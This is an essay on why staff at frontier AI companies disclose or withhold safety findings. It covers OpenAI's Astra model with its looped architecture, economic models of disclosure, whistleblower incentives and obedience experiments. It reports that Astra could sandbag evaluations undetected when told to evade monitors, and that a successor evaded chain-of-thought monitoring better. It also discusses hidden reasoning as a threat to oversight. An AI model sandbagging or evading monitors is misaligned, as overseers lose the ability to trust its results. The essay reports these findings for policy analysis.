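# Career incentives, loyalty and secrecy in AI research organisations

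## AI findings, disclosure and the reasons for secrecy

In AI research, disclosure means passing a result to someone who can use it or act on it, such as a manager, a board of directors, a regulator, other scientists or the public. Much of the most consequential research now happens inside a few frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff often know things about these models well before anyone else. Pay, contracts, promotion, loyalty to colleagues and fear of punishment can all affect whether employees disclose what they know. So can confidentiality rules, many of which exist for good reasons.

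### Capability findings and safety-relevant findings

A capability finding is a result that makes AI systems more powerful, such as a better training method or model architecture (the layout of a model's internal computations). A safety-relevant finding is evidence about whether an AI system could cause serious harm, such as a failed test or an incident. Competitors would pay for a capability finding, but a safety-relevant finding usually has little resale value and can stop the company that made it from launching a product.

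Rival AI companies sometimes publish safety work together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its authors. The same people would be unlikely to publish together on how to train a stronger model. The paper is about the chain of thought, the working that a "reasoning" model writes out before it answers. People and automatic monitors can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and monitorability is how well they can follow what a model is doing from it.

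Some findings are of both kinds, such as the design of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A conventional language model passes information forward through a stack of layers, each of which performs some arithmetic on it, to produce a token (a word or part of one), then repeats the process for the next token. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, or looping, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model runs through some layers two or more times before it produces a token. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggests that running a 100-layer model through its layers twice could bring its reasoning close to that of a 200-layer model while using less memory. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones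 with 50% to 90% less computing power.

The safety problem comes from the same mechanism as the capability, because the extra passes leave no text behind and nobody can read whatever reasoning happens in them. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, given nine months before Astra's release, Korbak (2025) listed a shift towards such hidden reasoning among four threats to monitoring.

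How much looping reduces Astra's monitorability is disputed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the general decline in monitorability to other causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He does not list architecture. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that a looped layer adds hidden computation just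 as an ordinary extra layer does, so a bigger conventional model would show the same effect.

However, Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. That seems a lot for size alone to explain. The fall in monitorability is clear, since OpenAI measured it and published the result. But outsiders cannot work out how much of it comes from looping without details of the architecture, which are also what a competitor would most like to have.

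### Who can be told, and what they can do

The possible audiences for a finding have very different powers.

- A manager can order a fix, repeat a test, hold a model back or give the researcher time to dig further. The manager can also let the matter drop, and may have a launch date to meet.
- A board of directors can overrule the executives, delay a release or replace the chief executive, but it depends heavily on what those executives choose to put in front of it.
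- An outside evaluator is an independent body that a company lets examine its models, records or staff's work. METR, an American nonprofit, is one. It can check the company's claims and tell the public what it concluded, within whatever access the company has granted.
- A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties where the law gives it those powers. It can also collect incident reports from many companies and notice a pattern that no single company would see.
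- A journal or conference can put the work before expert referees and let other laboratories try to reproduce it. This is slow, and the readers include people who will build on a dangerous method.
- The press can force a public answer within days. It is badly placed to check a technical claim.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. They recommended work on three measures together: protection for whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it), third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release.

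Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped write a proposal that companies should agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Balesni said that in the summer of 2026 he shared the proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He also said that, with OpenAI's authorisation, he gave a version stripped of company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research.

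The public learned about Astra's design from a news scoop. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" on X and said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture in future. Raschka also thought it possible that the journalist had misunderstood the method. Readers were left unsure what exactly OpenAI had built.

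### Openness as the norm, and the case for secrecy

Science has a presumption in favour of publishing. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote the classic statement of it in 1942, in an essay later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. He described four norms to which scientists hold one another. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, regardless of who made it. Communism (later writers prefer "communalism") means that findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness restrains scientists from bending their work towards private gain, and organised scepticism obliges them to test claims before accepting them. Secrecy violates communalism, and it also prevents organised scepticism because other scientists cannot test a result they have not seen. Merton noticed that communalism conflicts with an economy that treats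 technology as private property, a conflict that every frontier AI company faces.

The commercial argument for trade secrets is serious. A company may spend a fortune on computing time for failed experiments before it finds a method that works, and a rival could then copy the method from a well-written paper. Patents offer poor protection because the applicant has to describe the invention, and an infringer can use it inside a data centre without being detected. Without secrecy, companies would have less reason to look for new methods.

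Safety is another argument for the same secrecy, and it is strongest in the Astra case. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying looped designs and pushing them further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning. If they are right, publishing a full description of Astra's architecture would increase that risk.

Trade secrets also keep information from people who are not competitors. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that proprietary algorithms resist discovery and scrutiny, and gives the example of courts that deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

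Preventing theft is another reason for secrecy. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the owner's safeguards, and every extra person who knows how the company stores and protects the weights is another target for spies. A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in, by training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and of copying chains of thought in particular.

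OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main motive was to protect the chain of thought from "supervision pressure", and that preventing distillation was secondary. If OpenAI trained a model to make its reasoning presentable to customers, the model might learn to leave out the parts most useful for monitoring. This is among the most defensible reasons for secrecy, because hiding the reasoning from the public helps the company's own monitors keep seeing it.

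The danger of misuse is the reason for secrecy that should persuade the most people, including those who care nothing for a company's profits. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that it would open the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first, then widen access for defensive work. Nobody can withdraw an attack method once it is public, and defenders need time to fix the flaws the model can exploit. This justifies withholding attack methods and restricting access to the model, but not concealing that the danger exists, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

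### Telling confidentiality from suppression

Suppression means protecting the organisation by withholding a finding from people with a legitimate need for it. Outsiders can rarely observe the motive, and a company with a real reason for secrecy can also use that reason to hide suppression. It is easier to ask who is denied the finding, for how long, and who decides.

Ordinary confidentiality keeps a finding from competitors and attackers but lets the people responsible for acting on it see it. When a company also withholds the finding from its board, its evaluator or a regulator with legal authority, protecting trade secrets is a much weaker justification, because those readers can accept a duty of confidentiality.

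In computer security, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Anyone can check whether that deadline has passed, whereas Pachocki's promise to say more about Astra's architecture "in the future" has no deadline.

A decision about whether to disclose a finding deserves more trust when it is made by someone whose launch, bonus or reputation doesn't depend on it, or when such a person can at least review it and say publicly that something has been left out.

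Anthropic's arrangement with METR in autumn 2026 had mixed results for disclosure. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would give evaluators deep access instead. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received this access and that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

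METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This looks like confidentiality if judged by who was denied the information. The case for calling it that looks weaker when we consider who decided what to withhold, because Anthropic chose the redactions and readers who want to check METR's reasoning mostly have to take METR's word. If the agreement had also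 forbidden METR to mention the redactions, they would have been much harder to defend.

### From the OpenAI Charter to the GPT-4 report

When it was founded in 2015, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish, and its retreat from that promise is the best documented in the field. In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, the company still committed to publishing most of its research. But it expected safety and security concerns to reduce traditional publishing in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Its publication policy thus distinguished between capability findings and safety-relevant findings.

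The forecast came true within a year, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 was a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a paper describing the design and released a much smaller version of the model, but it withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

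In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, without saying which reason applied to which detail. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing of the two. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical detail to additional third parties, who would advise it on weighing competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it set no date for telling the public.

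### Disclosure of model designs in 2026

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was publishing a good deal about how its models behave but little about how it builds them. When it launched Astra, it reported the model's loss of monitorability. It also reported that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding from the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The architecture remains among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

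Anthropic told employees to share information with its evaluator, METR, except in certain categories, the Hindustan Times reports. One of these is "model architectures", which Anthropic withholds because it considers the risk of leaks high. Current and former Google DeepMind staff say that the company has also tightened its rules for publishing research. Developers that release their weights for download cannot keep the architecture secret, since nobody can run the weights without knowing it.

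OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they said this after OpenAI had dismissed Balesni and two colleagues. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, while Balesni said they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of corporate interests.

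Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is the most detailed request for disclosure so far, though it does not call for the full design. It centres on a measure called opaque serial depth, roughly the number of computing steps a model can take one after another without writing anything that people can read. Looping a whole stack of 100 layers twice would about double this depth. Pachocki has in effect already made a claim of this sort by saying on X that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but outsiders have only his word for it.

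Redwood Research wants companies to report such figures, have them independently verified, and include internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It also asks them to let outside experts see unredacted results of monitorability tests, perhaps every six months, and to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Redwood admits that this would mean giving up some intellectual property.

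Redwood thinks an evaluator could verify the depth figures without seeing the architecture. It might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to blow the whistle to the evaluator. The reliability of the published figures would then depend on whether people who know the true ones are willing to speak up.

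## What theory predicts about who stays silent

Economists have tried to predict when people who know something unwelcome will speak up, mostly by asking what they gain by staying silent. The answer differs for a company, an employee acting alone and a group of colleagues who all know the same thing.

### Why a company's silence should give it away

In theory, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who knows several facts about his product and earns more commission the more a customer buys. He can withhold any fact but cannot lie, perhaps because the customer can check what he says or because the law forbids it. The customer knows he would mention anything favourable, so she assumes whatever he leaves out is very bad. He therefore does better to tell her everything.

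The same reasoning applies to a market with many companies. Suppose, for example, that AI models score between 0 and 1 on a safety test, with every score equally likely, and that customers pay according to the score they expect. If every company kept quiet, customers would assume the average, 0.5, and any company with a higher score would gain by publishing it. Once those companies did, the silent ones would average 0.25, so companies scoring between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until even the weakest companies have nothing to gain from silence.

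As Milgrom pointed out, his result depends on the strong assumption that the customer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a customer with time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the customer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those she heard. Something similar can happen with the safety document for a new model. It may contain dozens of results, but many people read only the summary, which the company writes.

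### How doubt about testing protects bad results

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. A company that never ran a test cannot prove it, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company that ran the test and disliked the result.

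Suppose again, as an illustration, that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that each company ran the test with probability p. Companies with good scores publish them and companies with bad scores keep quiet. Somewhere in between is a threshold, T, at which publishing and keeping quiet are worth the same. A silent company may be untested, in which case customers expect the average score of 0.5. Or it may have scored below T, in which case they expect T/2. Weighting these two possibilities by how common they are, and setting the result equal to T, gives:

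T = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

The solution is:

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If half of all companies ran the test (p = 0.5), T is 0.41, so those companies withhold the worst 41% of results. If 90% ran it (p = 0.9), they withhold the worst 24%.

More testing therefore brings more disclosure. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the share of all companies that publish a result rises from 29% to 68%. But the share that hide a result hardly changes (21% and 22%), because more companies have a bad result to hide. That share falls much further only when nearly every company tests, reaching 9% at p = 0.99.

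Bad news from another source can lead a silent manager to disclose his own. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered investors who learn bad news independently of the manager. If his result is less bad than they now fear, he has a reason to publish it, and publishing it reveals that he had been withholding it.

A company may also stay silent because disclosure has a cost, such as giving competitors useful information. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, sets out a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which a company publishes only if its news is good enough to cover that cost. On the illustrative scale from 0 to 1, a cost of 0.1 would lead companies to withhold the worst 20% of results, even if everyone knew that all of them had run the test.

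Smith argues in *Disclosure and Financial Markets* that cost is the more likely explanation for managers' silence when they clearly have the information. That would apply to any safety test that a frontier AI company has publicly promised to run before a release. Dye's explanation better fits prototypes used only internally, since outsiders may not know that the prototype exists, let alone whether anyone tested it. Redwood's request for figures on internal prototypes is meant to address this lack of outside knowledge.

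These models assume that a bad product harms the customer, who therefore pays less when the seller is silent. That assumption fits AI companies badly. People who buy an AI coding tool care about how well it writes code, and may be satisfied with a model that could also help a stranger mount a cyberattack. If they don't pay less when the company is silent about that risk, the unravelling never starts. A regulator could create pressure to disclose by refusing to permit a release when results are missing.

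It is also unclear what counts as bad news. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, it also advertised how capable the model was. Under the theory, silence is more likely about failures of control, such as a model that evades its monitors, yet OpenAI published Astra's loss of monitorability too. Managers in other industries also disclose more bad news than the theoretical models predict. Smith suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming, neither of which matters to a manager who cares only about today's share price.

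### Why a duty to disclose needs a duty to test

If a law requires a company to publish everything it finds, the company may decide not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms gather more information about the risks of their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet if the results are unfavourable.

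Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) argue in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller has to test and show them the result. If disclosure is mandatory, customers can assume that a silent, law-abiding seller ran no test, so silence no longer makes them suspicious.

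However, Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that society does better to make sellers disclose. Society loses little if nobody collects mere foreknowledge, which changes the price of a thing but not its value. A test showing that an AI model evades its monitors is far more useful, because the company can still fix the model or hold it back. A disclosure law that discouraged such tests would do harm, which lawmakers can avoid by requiring the tests as well.

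Disclosure rules would matter less if companies had to pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were at fault. In an earlier version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found that firms under this rule are indifferent about revealing risks, and that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. This result offers little reassurance about frontier AI, because the worst accidents could cause more damage than any company is able to pay for.

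Lawmakers would also have to set rules for the test itself. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. If a company reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold, readers cannot tell how far below it was. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces high quality but hides low quality by staying silent, since buyers may assume the test was inconclusive. A duty to report would therefore need to cover inconclusive results too.

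Penalties for hiding results can deter people less than expected. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who has to compensate buyers, in proportion to what they overpaid, if an investigator discovers that he withheld information. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages led to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent.

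A fine paid to the state would avoid this problem, but the fine has to be larger when detection is less likely. Suppose a company gains $100 million by hiding a failed test, and investigators would catch it one time in five. A fine of $400 million costs the company $80 million on average, so hiding the test still pays. To deter the company, either the fine has to exceed $500 million or investigators have to detect hidden tests more often. Employees who know which tests the company ran are best placed to help investigators.

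### What one employee stands to lose

An employee who is thinking of reporting a danger can weigh the expected benefits against the expected costs. In the simplest version, the employee reports if:

pB + R > qL

Here p is the chance that the report works (it no longer refers to testing), and B is the value the employee places on averting the harm. R is any reward, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss if it happens.

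An employee with $3 million to lose, much of it in unvested shares, might think that retaliation is as likely as not (q = 0.5) and that a report has a one in ten chance of working (p = 0.1). The expected loss is then $1.5 million, so with no reward, B has to exceed $15 million before reporting makes sense. B is what the employee would personally give up to prevent the harm, and most people do not have $15 million. If q were halved and p doubled, B would need to exceed only $3.75 million.

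| Illustrative safeguard | Term it changes | Value B must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $15 million |
| A ban on retaliation that employees believe in | q falls to 0.25 | $7.5 million |
| A regulator or outside evaluator with the power to act | p rises to 0.2 | $7.5 million |
| Both of these | q and p | $3.75 million |
| Contracts that let leavers keep most of their shares | L falls to $1 million | $5 million |
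| A guaranteed reward of $1 million | R | $5 million |
| A reward of $1 million, paid only if the report works | R, multiplied by p | $14 million |

The last row shows a risk in how lawmakers design rewards. If the authorities pay only after a successful case, the employee has to discount the reward by the chance of success. At a 10% chance, a $1 million reward is worth only $100,000 in advance.

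Anonymous reporting channels lower the risk of retaliation, but they can also lower the chance that a report leads to action if nobody can ask the employee follow-up questions. A ban on retaliation does little for employees who expect their report to be ignored, because they have hardly any reason to report even when the risk is almost zero.

The inequality leaves out the fall in share value that a successful report may cause by stopping a launch. Staff at AI companies often own shares, so they can lose money this way even if nobody retaliates. If the employee in the example would lose $1 million on shares already earned, B has to exceed $16 million instead of $15 million.

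The size of L is also hard to judge. A well-known researcher could probably find another job within weeks. But there are only a few frontier AI companies, and the others may not want to hire someone who reported a previous employer. The value of q can't be derived from theory either, and has to come from surveys and counts of real cases.

Some employees would report a danger whatever the consequences for themselves. The model can represent their conscience as a very large B, but it then explains little about their behaviour. It also leaves out the possibility that the employee is wrong. Stronger protection and larger rewards will bring in mistaken reports as well as true ones, so whoever receives the reports needs the skill to distinguish between them.

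### Careers, agreement and the price of publishing

Reputation is part of what an employee can lose, and it affects people long before they think of reporting anything. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1982, republished 1999), the economist Bengt Holmström explained that employers cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from past results and set future pay accordingly. People therefore work hard to look able even without a bonus. This incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about them.

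This rewards only results that employers can see. A young researcher who helped to launch a famous model can point to it when applying for jobs, but one whose finding delayed a launch may have nothing to show, particularly if the finding is confidential. The theory doesn't always predict silence, because nonprofits and government institutes also hire AI safety researchers, and some of these employers may value a record of having raised the alarm.

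Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains why employees might distort a report that they could have made honestly. A manager who cannot directly check an employee's finding compares it with her own impression and rewards the employee when the two match. An employee who has some idea of what she thinks therefore has an incentive to move the report closer to it.

Suppose a tester finds that a model obeys 8% of dangerous requests and gathers that the manager expects about 2%. If the tester's pay depends on agreeing with the manager, reporting 5% is safer for the tester than reporting 8%. The manager then gets a blend of the tester's opinion and her own instead of the independent opinion she wanted. Stronger incentives make the problem worse, so a company that needs candid reports may do better to pay testers a flat salary. Prendergast's argument matters more for questions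 of judgement, such as whether a model's odd behaviour in an experiment is a warning or a fluke, than for tests that another team can easily rerun.

Scientists also care about publishing. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern tried to measure how much by comparing the job offers that individual young biologists had received. Employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay. He compared offers to the same person because the most able scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which hides the trade-off when different people are compared.

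If scientists will accept lower pay in order to publish, companies can offer them more to work in secret. Those who care most about openness will tend to go elsewhere, leaving staff who mind secrecy less. But Stern's biologists were choosing between fairly ordinary salaries, and a fifth of a pay package worth several million dollars is a much larger sacrifice. Some researchers may also accept secrecy because they can study the most capable models only at a frontier company.

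### When many people know

When several employees know the same secret, each can hope that another will speak first. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone in the group benefits if at least one person acts, and everyone loses if nobody does, but whoever acts ends up worse off than those who leave it to others. Each person therefore does best to speak only if nobody else will.

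If the colleagues cannot agree on who should speak, each has to guess what the others will do. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person stays silent with the probability that makes speaking and waiting equally good for the others. Let N be the number of people, and let c be what a person loses by speaking, as a share of the benefit each person gets if anyone speaks. Someone who speaks gets 1 − c for certain. Someone who waits gets 1 if any of the other N − 1 people speaks, and otherwise nothing. The two options are worth the same on average when each person stays silent with probability c^(1/(N−1)), so the chance that nobody speaks is c^(N/(N−1)).

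As an illustration, suppose that speaking costs 30% of the benefit.

| People who know | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 9% |
| 10 | 87% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 30% |

The theory predicts that a danger known to a hundred people is more likely to go unreported than one known to two. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested this kind of situation in the laboratory with groups of three to about a hundred people, who each played once. A higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups, and volunteering did not rise or fall steadily with group size. Earlier experiments also found more volunteering than the equilibrium predicts. The idea that people wait for one another is therefore better supported than the exact percentages the theory predicts.

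The game implies that secrecy inside AI companies can make silence more likely. Restricting a finding to two people should make each feel more responsible for it, but it also makes a leak easy to trace, which increases the speaker's expected loss. If that loss rose from 30% to 60% of the benefit, the chance that neither would speak would be 36%, higher than the chance that a hundred people would all stay silent at the smaller loss.

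A company can solve much of the problem by naming one person whose job is to report. Employees can also sign a joint letter, since fifty people are harder to punish than one. If what each person stands to lose falls fast enough as others join in, a large group can even become more likely to act than a small one. In practice, someone who is already rich or about to leave has less to lose than their colleagues, who may reasonably wait for that person to act.

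### Leaving, complaining and loyalty

Employees who are unhappy with a company can resign or try to change things by speaking up. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). In a Wall Street Journal column on the book, Roger Lowenstein (2025) notes that exit is forceful but its meaning can be unclear. A researcher who resigns without explanation might have had a better offer.

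According to Lowenstein, exit also rules out using voice later. That is only partly true of AI researchers. After leaving, they can still talk to a regulator or a journalist if their contracts and the law allow it, but they lose access to new evidence and to colleagues who could act on it.

Loyalty makes people less likely to leave, and Hirschman argued that it can also strengthen voice, his term for speaking up. Loyal members care about what becomes of the organisation and expect to be there to see it, so they have more reason to try to put things right. They are most persuasive when they could leave but have not yet left. Hirschman had in mind loyalty to an organisation and its purpose. Loyalty to a manager or a close-knit team could work differently if speaking up would get a friend into trouble.

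In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organisation's leaders can choose policies that persuade members to stay, and voice gives members a share of what everyone gains when they do. This would give a star researcher whom rivals are eager to hire far more influence than a junior tester whom the company can easily replace, even if the tester is the one who found the problem.

Hirschman also saw that an organisation can weaken its members' threat to leave by making departure expensive. Unvested equity does this, because an employee who would lose $3 million by resigning cannot easily threaten to resign, and the executives know that. Companies give staff unvested shares mainly to stop rivals from poaching them, but the shares also weaken internal criticism.

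People can also stay too long. Hirschman was troubled by American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government, believing they could do more good from inside. A safety researcher may reason that somebody less careful would take over the job if they left. This may well be correct, but the same argument could justify staying through almost anything, and it becomes more tempting when the job pays well.

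Hirschman pointed out that people cannot fully escape a public harm by leaving the organisation that causes it, because the harm still affects them. A former employee who believes that a company is building something dangerous to everyone therefore has a reason to keep speaking about it.

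## Experiments on loyalty, obedience and reporting

The models above assume that people know what they would do in a given situation. The social psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange tested that assumption in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). They gave one group of students the chance to report an unethical experiment and asked another group what they would do in the same position.

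### What people do and what they predict

In Amsterdam, 149 students each met an experimenter who was planning a study of sensory deprivation, in which people spend a long time unable to see or hear anything. He made it clear that the study was risky and that he meant to hide the risks. He asked each student to write a message persuading others at the university to take part. Students who thought the study unethical could tick a box on a form from the university's ethics committee and put the form in a mailbox.

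| | Complied | Refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 149 students did | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| What 138 other students said they would do | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| What those 138 expected of a typical fellow student | 19% | 44% | 37% |

People's predictions about others were slightly more realistic than their predictions about themselves, but still far from accurate. Surveys that ask employees whether they would report a danger may be unreliable for the same reason. The researchers also found no significant personality differences among the students who complied, those who refused and those who reported, but with only 14 reporters, the study could have detected only large differences.

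Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a similar experiment with 600 students in Palermo, split into six groups. This time they counted only refusals. In the basic version, 21% refused, while 86% of a group who only read a description said they would. The gap appeared again in a second country, although two of the three original researchers ran both experiments. They caution that asking "What would you do?" may itself suggest that something is wrong, and that some students may have thought they were just helping the experimenter.

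Obedience is not always this high. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (2010), the same two researchers told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30% obeyed throughout. Obedience may have been lower because the person they had to insult was taking part in the same session, whereas the sensory deprivation study would have harmed strangers who had not yet volunteered. Any harm from an unsafe AI model would also lie in the future and fall mostly on strangers.

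### When colleagues object

In another version of the Palermo experiment, two actors posing as fellow students told the experimenter that his plan was wrong and refused to write anything. Refusals among the real participants rose to 76%. When the experimenter only mentioned that the previous student had refused, the figure was 26%, not significantly different from that in the basic version. Stanley Milgram had found something similar in his obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. After watching others refuse to continue, 90% of participants also refused.

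This need not contradict the volunteer's dilemma, in which people stay silent because a colleague might speak, because each student in Palermo had a message to write and could not leave the decision to anyone else. A colleague's open objection may make it easier to refuse an order, but may also make a second report seem unnecessary. It has neither effect if nobody sees it, so a company that keeps its teams' work secret from one another may unintentionally weaken dissent.

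Some participants refused more to avoid inconvenience than on grounds of conscience. When the experimenter added that anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings, 59% refused. One of them said the research was valuable but the meetings were too much.

### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed that people deciding whether to report someone weigh fairness (treating everyone the same) against loyalty (favouring their own group). They ran five studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

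In the first study, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.3 when the offender was a stranger and 4.3 when it was a close relative. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28), though neither value predicted reporting on its own.

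The team then tried to change people's priorities by having 142 participants write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favour of justice scored 5.0 for willingness to report, against 4.5 for the others. In a repeat with 151 people, the scores were 4.7 and 4.3. Most of the effect was on willingness to report friends and relatives, and there was no significant difference for strangers.

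Another 135 people described a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported someone gave fairness as their reason, while those who had decided against it gave loyalty. This is weaker evidence, since people may choose a flattering reason afterwards.

Only the last study measured behaviour. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers. They then saw careless typing, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend barring that person from future studies. On a combined measure of reporting, the fairness group scored 4.4 and the loyalty group 3.7.

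These effects are modest and the samples are small. No group wrote a neutral essay, so it is impossible to tell whether thinking about fairness increased reporting or thinking about loyalty reduced it. Oddly, the essays changed how people treated an unknown typist, although they had made almost no difference for strangers in the earlier studies.

In *Nobody Likes a Rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2013) let participants report members of their own group who lied for money. In fixed groups, reporting was common enough to make lying unprofitable. Groups that could choose their members tended to shun people who had reported lies, even when the group itself was honest. This is worrying for AI research, where team leaders choose whom to hire and researchers often move between companies with people they already know. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe a similar tension in a review of the field.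 Groups cooperate more when members can report one another, but people who have taken part in something questionable often belittle those who object to it.

Loyalty can also be a reason to report, as Hirschman's account of voice suggests. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that would-be whistleblowers choose between different loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness. They found that the choice depends on how abstractly a person thinks about the situation, and suggest drawing employees' attention to the larger groups they belong to. An AI researcher might feel loyal to a team, to the company's stated mission and to the public, and these loyalties can conflict.

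Hildreth and colleagues (2016) studied whether group loyalty leads to unethical behaviour. Harvard revoked the tenure of one co-author, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Other researchers' work is a better basis for claims about the effect of loyalty.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

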